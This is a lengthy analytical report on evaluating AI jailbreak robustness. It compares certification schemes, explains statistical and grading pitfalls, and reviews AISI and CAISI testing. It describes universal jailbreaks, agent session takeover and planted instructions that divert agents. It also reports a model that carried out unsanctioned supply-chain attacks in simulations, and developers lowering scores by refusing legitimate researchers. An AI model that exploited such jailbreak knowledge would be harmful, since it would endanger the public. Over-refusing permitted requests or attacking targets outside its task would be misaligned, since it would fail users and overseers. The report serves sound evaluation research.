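Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. An issuer can sound out several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable opinion, a practice known as ratings shopping. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies from 2011 that found signs of bias. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings given to the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations,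 which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

In 2008 the attorney general of New York agreed with the rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront. An agency that gets its fee before it delivers an opinion has less reason to favor the client, though it may still want repeat business. The same rule could apply to AI testing, where a developer might commission several private assessments and publish the most favorable. Bond ratings are eventually tested, however, because borrowers either repay or default, and investors who relied on a bad rating lose their own money. Robustness tests get no such check if a system's jailbreaks stay secret.

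The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards, is a closer parallel to AI safeguards because real attackers look for whatever the evaluator missed. A vendor chooses and pays a licensed commercial laboratory to examine its product. In 2001 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that this encourages vendors to look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions. Government bodies license the laboratories and review their work before a certificate is issued, which could limit leniency, but official oversight of auditors in Gujarat did not prevent false reports. Anderson argued from incentives and did not measure how often laboratories were lenient, whereas the Gujarat study measured this for auditors.

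The certificates are also narrow in scope, and AI testing would have the same problem. Each one covers a particular version and configuration of a product, tested against security claims that the vendor has a large part in writing. An accurate certificate can therefore give a buyer little information about the attack that worries him. A certificate for an AI model might likewise cover biological misuse but not cyberattacks, or last month's classifiers but not the current ones.

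### Trust seals on websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. Visitors tended to take the seal as a sign that a site was generally safe. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) tested whether they were right, using data on about half a million popular sites.

The data came from SiteAdvisor, a security company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. Its automated systems entered a different email address in each web form they found and counted the junk mail that arrived. They also used virtual computers to install the software that sites offered and look for spyware. By these tests, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one.

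A seal gives a visitor good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy).

By Edelman's counts, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

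Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe had little reason to refuse their fees. It relied heavily on sites' own reports. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not find that any of them required a member to change anything. Its first members were mostly reputable, and Edelman thinks their reputations added value to the seals of later members. None of the 28 members in January 1998 failed his later tests, but 3.4% of the members on the much longer January 2006 list did.

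TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that it rejected 12% of applicants on average and that every certified site had to change something first. Even if both statements were true, certified sites could still be less trustworthy than average if untrustworthy sites were much more eager to apply. TRUSTe had a better defence, which was that it had mainly promised that sites would disclose how they used personal data. Its rules did not limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer.

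The US consumer regulator, the FTC (2015), alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau, was a stricter competitor that did better but stayed small. It required applicants to belong to a local branch of the Bureau and to have a satisfactory record on complaints. About 1% of its certified sites in the data (3 of 287) were untrustworthy, but with so few bad sites, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates in all, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

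Growth would be less of a problem in AI because a certifier would examine a handful of leading developers instead of thousands of websites. The confusion about what the seal covered is more likely to recur. People could easily mistake a label confirming that a developer has published a safety policy and follows its own procedures for one confirming that its model is hard to jailbreak.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

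The best-known success for published quality scores is the restaurant hygiene grade in Los Angeles County. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county ordered restaurants to display their inspection results as a letter grade in the window.

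Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential tax data. Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not respond to their hygiene scores. With the cards, restaurants that earned an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. The cards also raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Scores improved nearly as much in cities that were slow to make display compulsory. That fits the theory that good sellers will disclose voluntarily, although these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

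Higher scores could reflect more lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens, since an inspector who knows that a grade affects a restaurant's income may hesitate to deduct a point that would lower it. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records and found that admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. This result made the study famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates they examined.

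Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found another explanation. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the grade cards, and illness was already falling across the region when the cards arrived. The original method produced the same apparent benefit in other Southern Californian counties, although none of them had changed its grading.

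Jin and Leslie (2019) answered that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. The grades may still have affected health. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues noted that better-designed tests were too weak to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions.

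The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But without the hospital evidence, it is less certain how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives another reason to doubt the grades. It found that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable.

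Customers seem to respond to scores that are easy to see. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the City of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. An AI buyer who has to find a robustness result in the middle of a long technical document may respond less than a diner who sees a letter grade on the door.

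Diners also have a direct reason to care, because they are the ones who get ill. The restaurant case is therefore a reasonable guide to prompt injection, where the AI customer is the victim, but a poor guide to misuse. Kitchens also have no adversary looking for hazards that the inspector's checklist misses, so a kitchen that passes an inspection is probably still fairly clean the next day. A jailbreak found the day after a red-teaming test can make the test result obsolete for every user of the model at once.

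Leslie doubted that the result would apply everywhere. In a 2005 article from his business school, Stanford GSB, he gave the example of health insurers, which might change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria even if the criteria were poor. Something similar had already happened with surgeons.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing individual hospitals' and surgeons' death rates after coronary bypass surgery. A surgeon can improve this figure by operating better or by operating on healthier people. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 80 have a 1% risk of dying and 20 have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If he turns away the 20 sickest, it drops to 1% without any improvement in his skill.

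The published figures allowed for how ill the patients were, but a doctor who examines a patient can notice risks that are missing from the formula. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether hospitals used this advantage to improve their scores by avoiding difficult cases. They studied the records of elderly patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, before and after the report cards. They included patients who might have needed surgery, whether or not they got it, so the patients a hospital avoided would still be in the data.

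Hospitals in the two states offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. The report cards also helped match patients with hospitals that suited them better. But overall, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients, and concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

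For AI developers, the equivalent of the difficult patient is the biologist or security researcher whose requests resemble an attacker's. If buyers see only an attack success rate, a developer can lower it by refusing these people more often, without stopping a determined attacker. As with surgery, detecting this requires studying the people who were turned away. A robustness score would need to be accompanied by the rate at which the model refuses legitimate requests, including those that resemble attacks.

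The surgical scores were based on actual deaths, whereas robustness scores are based on what red-teamers managed to do, which may differ from what real attackers will do. Even death counts can mislead patients when hospitals choose whom to treat, so a score based on a chosen set of attacks needs at least as much care.

### Why some schemes worked

Independent testing made a large difference in Gujarat, while TRUSTe, which was paid by those it certified, did badly. But independence was not enough for the surgeons' report cards. The published figures did not come from testers chosen by the hospitals, yet hospitals still had an easier way to raise their scores than improving care. In Gujarat, paying a compliant auditor had been the cheapest way to get a good reading. Once that became difficult, cleaning up was often the best remaining option for the worst polluters.

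The schemes that changed sellers' behaviour also delivered the result to someone who could act on it. In Los Angeles, diners saw it at the restaurant door. In Gujarat, it went to the regulator, which had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten in the year before the trial. Neither the people who bought the factories' cloth nor those who breathed the smoke played a part. Gujarat is the more useful precedent for safeguards against misuse of an AI model, because such misuse, like pollution, mainly harms people outside the transaction. It suggests that honest testing can work without help from customers if a regulator is already able and willing to punish bad results.

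Gujarat's regulator had another advantage that an AI regulator would not have. Auditors and engineers could agree on what to measure and how, and pollution does not adapt to get past controls as jailbreak attackers do. Making testers honest can therefore solve most of the problem for pollution, but even an honest and skilful tester may not be able to measure jailbreak robustness.

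## Measurement studies: what a red-team test can show about the worst case

Jailbreak robustness depends on the easiest attack that works, but testers can try only some attacks, so even a careful test can make a system look much harder to break than it is. Researchers have studied how large this error can be and have found further errors in how testers count successes and compare systems.

### Why a test gives only an upper bound

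Let *A* be the set of all possible attacks on a system and *c*(*a*) the cost of making attack *a* work, which is infinite if it never does. The system's robustness is the lowest of these costs:

*R* = min *c*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*.

Testers who try a smaller set of attacks find the lowest cost in that set, which is at least *R*. Suppose the cheapest working attack costs $200 and the testers never think of it. If the cheapest one they find costs $5,000, they will report $5,000. If they find no working attack, they can report only how much they spent looking.

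Once someone has broken a system for $5,000 and others have repeated the attack, the system costs at most $5,000 to break until its developer changes it, whereas a failed attempt doesn't establish a maximum cost.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading a low attack success rate can be. They retested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put substantial resources into them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers also checked by hand that these successes were real.

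This is a good reason to distrust a low score on a fixed test, but it doesn't show how robust commercial systems are. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence on its own, whereas a product usually has several layers of defence. They also assumed an attacker with a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much that would cost.

### Four measures of robustness

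| Measure | What the tester records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on a fixed set | Share of listed attacks that get past the safeguards | Ignores every attack that isn't on the list |
| Success within one attempt | Chance that a single try gets past the safeguards | Attackers can try again |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Time that skilled people need to find one | Depends on the experts and on luck |
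| Dollars to break | Estimated spending before a search finds a reliable jailbreak | Depends on the attacker's tools and methods |

The first two measures are easy to repeat, but they are averages and don't show the effort needed to break the system. A system that blocks 99 of 100 listed attacks has an attack success rate of 1%, even if the remaining attack is a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy.

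Expert hours are a more relevant measure, but a single result is very noisy. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in any minute of work and needs five hours on average. About one search in 20 will take less than 15 minutes, and one in 20 more than 15 hours. If testers search two equally robust systems once each, the times will differ at least threefold in half of all cases and at least fortyfold in about one case in 20. Experts who work through a list of known ideas probably vary less than this. Still, a difference between three hours and five is almost no evidence about which system is stronger, while a gap as wide as the one the AI Security Institute found, between 10 minutes and seven hours, probably reflects a real difference in robustness.

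The safety research group FAR.AI has made the most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of a jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tried each combination on eight dangerous requests in a subject such as chemistry, and those that worked on at least half went on to another 24. If a combination also worked on at least half of those, they called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that subject.

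Their estimate of the cost is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate,

with a correction for candidates that are near-copies of each other. At 5 cents an attempt, 50 candidates and 20 attempts on each, for example, a break would cost $50.

Timm and colleagues failed to jailbreak two of the four flagship models. For these, they estimated with 95% confidence that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 in each subject. But this minimum rises with the number of failed candidates, so it mainly measures how long they kept trying. When none of 1,000 random candidates works, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the whole pool would, so a pool of 100 million could still contain almost 300,000 working jailbreaks. The pool also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so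 the cheapest real attack could cost much less than $14,200.

The results also depended heavily on the attacker's skill. On the model that broke most often, random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks from 1,000 candidates, and the expert produced 385 from 500. Cost estimates for the same model also varied, from a typical $164 for an attacker who first screened candidates cheaply to $925 for one who didn't. But the expert and the random search found the same weak points, and the order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the method is better at ranking models than at estimating the cost of a break.

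### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In a public contest in November 2026, listed on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of participants' attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded, compared with 11.4% for the least resistant. The table applies the formula to these two rates and to rates of 1% and 5%.

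| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A low success rate for one attempt can therefore mean near-certain failure against an attacker who keeps trying. The number of attempts also determines whether success rates reveal differences between models. After one attempt, the rate for the easiest model to jailbreak is 38 times the rate for the hardest, but after 1,000 attempts the two rates are nearly equal. A tester could preserve the difference by reporting how many attempts give an attacker a 50% chance of success, which by this formula is about six for the easiest model and 231 for the hardest.

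Researchers sometimes compare jailbreak success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published result in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the older one had a single response. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which tested eight methods on three small models, found that changing the number of responses allowed could reverse the methods' ranking.

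Real attempts aren't independent, though. Some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and an average success rate doesn't show this. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, about 63% of them will succeed within 100 tries. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average is again 1%, but 100 tries succeed on no more requests than one try does. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to predict success over many attempts from a few attempts on each request. The prediction applies only to the kind of attack that the testers repeated.

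Attackers also differ in skill and learn as they go. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a bad idea will do worse. In Gray Swan's November contest, participants succeeded on 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts, but about three-quarters of the 4,508 participants never succeeded. Some of them may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain some of the failures.

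Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. Without bans, the attacker would eventually succeed. With them, each account gives him about a 17% chance of succeeding before it is banned, so he will need about six accounts on average. The difficulty of a jailbreak therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open new accounts.

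Account bans also complicate testing. If a developer exempts testers from them, the results don't reflect part of the protection that real attackers face. Without an exemption, testers may be unable to finish. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated grading, excluded proprietary models partly because harmful queries often got accounts suspended.

### Errors in deciding what counts as a break

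Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers use an automated grader, usually another AI model, to decide which answers count as breaks. The system looks stronger than it is if the grader misses real breaks, and weaker if it counts harmless answers as breaks. Counting harmless answers can also push the reported cost of a break below the true cost, in which case the reported cost is not an upper bound.

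Graders differ greatly in how many successful jailbreaks they catch. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared them with the majority verdicts of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three general-purpose chat models caught between 6% and 65%. The choice of grader could change the measured success rate tenfold on the same answers.

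Even a grader with the same overall accuracy on two systems can make one look safer. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real breaks that the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts. On average, the reported rate will be

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, the grader detects 76% of successful attacks and miscounts 16% of harmless answers as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and miscounts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. A buyer comparing the reported rates would see a clear difference between the systems, although they are equally robust.

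Grading errors distort results much more when a test allows repeated attempts. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two graders scored the same 12 million answers from one small model. The success rate per answer was 4.4% under the first grader and 0.3% under the second. On the 20 hardest requests, the first grader wrongly counted about 1.4% of answers as breaks, and almost all the breaks it counted were false. By the formula for repeated attempts, a grader with that error rate would report a 76% chance of a break within 100 tries against a model that never gave harmful help.

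*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem in comparisons of attacks. People labelled 6,642 answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than chance. This exaggerates how unreliable they are in general, because people had labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. But the flagged answers determine a success rate. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many tries had the highest rate before the researchers corrected for false breaks and the lowest afterwards. Using a panel of graders didn't solve the problem, because sometimes all of them were wrong. Requiring several flagged answers to a request before concluding that the model had broken helped more.

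FAR.AI's grader more often made the opposite error of missing real breaks. When Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels, it had counted 2.3% of harmless answers as breaks and missed 23.6% of real breaks. If it missed that share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. They concluded that such errors didn't affect the comparison between models. However, they could compare the miss rate for only two models, because the 200 answers they checked from the other two contained no real breaks.

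Sometimes the request isn't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a widely used set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model's bad score can therefore come partly from answers that its developer allows.

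### Whether benchmarks agree

Even if a benchmark's grader is reliable, another benchmark might rank the same models differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, paired the requests from each of five popular safety benchmarks with all five scoring methods and tested the 25 combinations on 13 open models. They scored the same answers with every method, so random variation in the answers could not explain the differences between methods.

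One benchmark's own scoring method classed 97% of answers to its requests as unsafe, while the strictest of the other methods classed about 12% as unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally affected the results more than changing the requests did, although with 13 models this evidence is only suggestive. The rankings were more stable at the extremes. One model was always among the three safest, and two were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model's rank moved by nine places depending on the combination of requests and scoring method.

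The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. This is mildly encouraging for tests of whether a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks, because it is usually clearer what a harmful answer there would contain.

Agreement is weaker still for AI agents, which take actions such as sending email. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the benchmarks scored 0.10, no better than chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three benchmarks on 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22. An apparent trade-off between two of the measures, based on a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across all 18.

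These agent benchmarks cover different kinds of behaviour, so they can disagree without being wrong, but their disagreement is a reason not to combine them into a single safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of one such composite at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was based on only five models and had a plausible range of 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from nearly useless to quite reliable.

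### An attempt at a standard test

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, has tried to make jailbreak tests reproducible. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (February 2026) argued that most tests lack a principled way to choose attacks. The tests use mostly well-known tricks, and organisations may put different attacks under the same category label. If a system's score improves, nobody can be sure whether the system got better or the attacks changed.

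Maple and colleagues sorted attacks by how they work, assigned each to exactly one category, and sampled across the categories with documented code. The tester sends every request twice, first plainly and then as a jailbreak, and measures how much the safety score drops. But they withheld comparative results in February because they didn't yet know how the grader's accuracy varied across types of attack and thought a ranking might mislead people.

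The first full results came in October, when *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without a jailbreak to 18.7% with one, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. An earlier version of the benchmark had found a gap of 19.8 points, but the models, requests, attacks and grader had all changed, so the two figures don't show that models improved. The published success rates of individual attacks often did not replicate, partly because researchers define success differently and partly because newer models resist old attacks.

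Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have been robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the grader may have misclassified their answers. Maple and colleagues plan to use more models and more reliable human labels in the next version. The benchmark covers only known, single-message attacks, so even a perfect version would leave out the adaptive attackers who did so well against the 12 published defences.

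MLCommons keeps its exact attacks secret to stop developers from training on the test, and Gray Swan does the same with its benchmark questions. Secrecy makes a good score harder to fake, but most outsiders then have to trust the tester. MLCommons partly remedies this by letting authorised auditors and trusted researchers review the evidence.

### A system that changes during the test

A developer can replace a classifier without changing the model's name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave this as another reason for leaving out proprietary models, since nobody could later repeat the tests on the same system. Results can vary even without an update. Timm and colleagues found that when they sent the same dangerous request repeatedly, it was only sometimes blocked before it reached the model.

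Testers also have to decide whether to test a model alone or the whole system around it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index for which the company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. The company tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. The comparison is fair from an attacker's point of view, because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. It is less useful to a bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own classifiers.

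A fair test must also count refusals of harmless requests, or a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis therefore includes harmless requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. Such a system would do well on a test that contained only attacks.

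Artificial Analysis combines the two rates into one score that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. Any such weighting depends on a judgment about how many legitimate customers it is acceptable to refuse for each attack blocked, and a biology laboratory and a school may reasonably judge this differently. Publishing both rates lets each buyer choose its own weighting.

### Which measures can rank systems, and for how long

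Cost to break is the best basis for ranking systems because it is closest to what robustness means. The comparison is fair only if the same testers attack every system with the same tools, budget and standard of success, preferably more than once. Even then, a tenfold or greater difference between systems is easier to detect than a difference of half. Success per attempt can also rank systems against a particular kind of attack, if the testers have checked the grader on answers from each system. A fixed list of known attacks is useful mainly for finding weak systems, since a good score may mean only that the developer has seen the list.

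A ranking can go out of date when a developer fixes a break that testers found, or when someone invents a better attack than the ones that failed. Results should therefore include the version tested and the date.

In FAR.AI's tests of successive models, the two developers whose current models were never jailbroken had done equally well with their previous ones. A third had eliminated the 10 universal jailbreaks for biology that the expert had found in its earlier model, but its new model had as many as before, or more, in the other four subjects. A developer's overall standing may therefore carry over to its next model more reliably than its score in one subject. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, so a ranking from the start of that month would have been missing several current products by the end of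 it.

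## Testing with private access: government institutes and contracted assessors

To measure how hard a system is to break, testers need skilled attackers and, usually, the developer's help. The developer can exempt testers from account bans and show them why an attack failed. Developers give this help to two government institutes and a few private organisations. These testers probably know more about the robustness of commercial systems than anyone else outside the companies, but buyers see only part of what they find.

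### How the institutes test safeguards

In 2023, the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its staff had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025, according to its director Beaumont in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

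In a safeguard test, AISI's red team poses as an attacker. It looks for a universal jailbreak, using a range of requests that the developer's policy forbids. A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, so the team compares the accuracy of the jailbroken model's answers with that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The testers report what they find, the developer tries to block it, and the testers attack again.

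The developer decides how much the testers can see. When AISI's staff tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, they knew the exact wording of the policy the safeguards enforced. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decided whether to block an answer, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, notes that real attackers get none of this feedback. An outsider would therefore probably need longer to find the same jailbreak, but once it was found, others could copy it in minutes.

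CAISI also attacks American products before or soon after release. brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said that CAISI had found a way to take over the agent's session that worked about half the time, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI, which was looking for misuse, sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports in the same period.

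Part of both institutes' work is therefore helping developers fix flaws in their products at no charge. This is useful to the public, but it doesn't tell buyers which product is best.

### What AISI has found

AISI's December 2025 trends report is still its broadest public account of safeguard testing, and it describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models. The attacks on the two models worked about equally well once the testers had found them, so an attacker would have gained about as much from either model. AISI's expert needed seven hours on the stronger model, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

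AISI did not name the two models or say whether the same company made both. If one company made both, the finding shows how fast a developer can improve, but if two did, it might show a large gap between competitors, which would matter much more to a customer choosing between them. AISI wrote that it wanted to illustrate trends, not compare particular models or developers.

Robustness depends about as much on the type of harm as on the model, as Davies found with biological requests. AISI's report suggests two reasons. Developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one kind of misuse, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate customers. Coverage was patchy even within a category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, so a single figure for "hours to break" would hide these differences.

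A model's capability is a poor substitute for a direct measure of its robustness. In the data from AISI's competition with Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of difficult science questions accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The comparison measured robustness by the average success rate of a set of attacks, so it doesn't show how capability relates to the effort required for the easiest attack.

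Since then, AISI has published less about jailbreaks than about other dangers. It lists seven posts by its red team between January and late November 2026, and only one is about getting past safeguards against misuse. That post introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The other six are mostly about models that might cheat, sabotage research or evade monitoring.

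The institute did publish a jailbreak result for GPT-5.5 alongside its tests of the model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

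In July 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks that exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

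The similar times of seven hours in 2025, six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6 don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. The first figure is for biology and the others are for cyberattacks, which may be harder to block because so much legitimate security work looks the same. The testers have also improved. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so a constant number of hours could mean that both sides got better. To separate the two effects, the same people would have to retest old and new models with the same tools.

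### Which results name the model

CAISI has been much more direct about Chinese models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

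A fuller list of results doesn't support the simple rule that the institutes name foreign models and protect their partners' models, though this and AISI's anonymous trends report together suggest it.

| Model | Tester | Who told the public | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (2024) | Both institutes | Both institutes | In most cases, public jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards tested |
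| Two unnamed systems (2024–25) | AISI | AISI | One took 10 minutes to break, the other over seven hours |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (2025) | CAISI | CAISI | It complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common technique |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | AISI | AISI | A universal cyber jailbreak took six hours |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | AISI | Anthropic | Testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief window |
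| GPT-5.6 (2026) | AISI | OpenAI | Testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Both institutes | Both institutes | It trailed leading American models on cyber capability |

The first row comes from the institutes' joint *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published in November 2024, when both had "safety" in their names. Even then, they were willing to publish an unflattering result about a partner's named model. Companies have also disclosed some bad results themselves, as OpenAI did in its account of the GPT-5.6 tests. AISI's publications include an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but it covers the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not the strength of its safeguards.

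AISI has also criticised a partner's model by name on other matters. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested in simulations whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had switched off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt by itself, so the result does not show how hard those classifiers are to bypass.

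The public lacks a comparison between models. No row of the table shows two named models from partner companies tested by the same people in the same way. A buyer could try to compare the results for GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but AISI may have had different access and different amounts of time for each.

The strongest named comparison, CAISI's 94% for DeepSeek's model against 8% for American models, measures resistance to a common technique rather than to the strongest attacks. It is good evidence that DeepSeek's model was easy to break, but much weaker evidence that the American models are hard to break, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The public can therefore learn little about the worst case from this comparison, and most measurements of the worst case can't be compared with one another.

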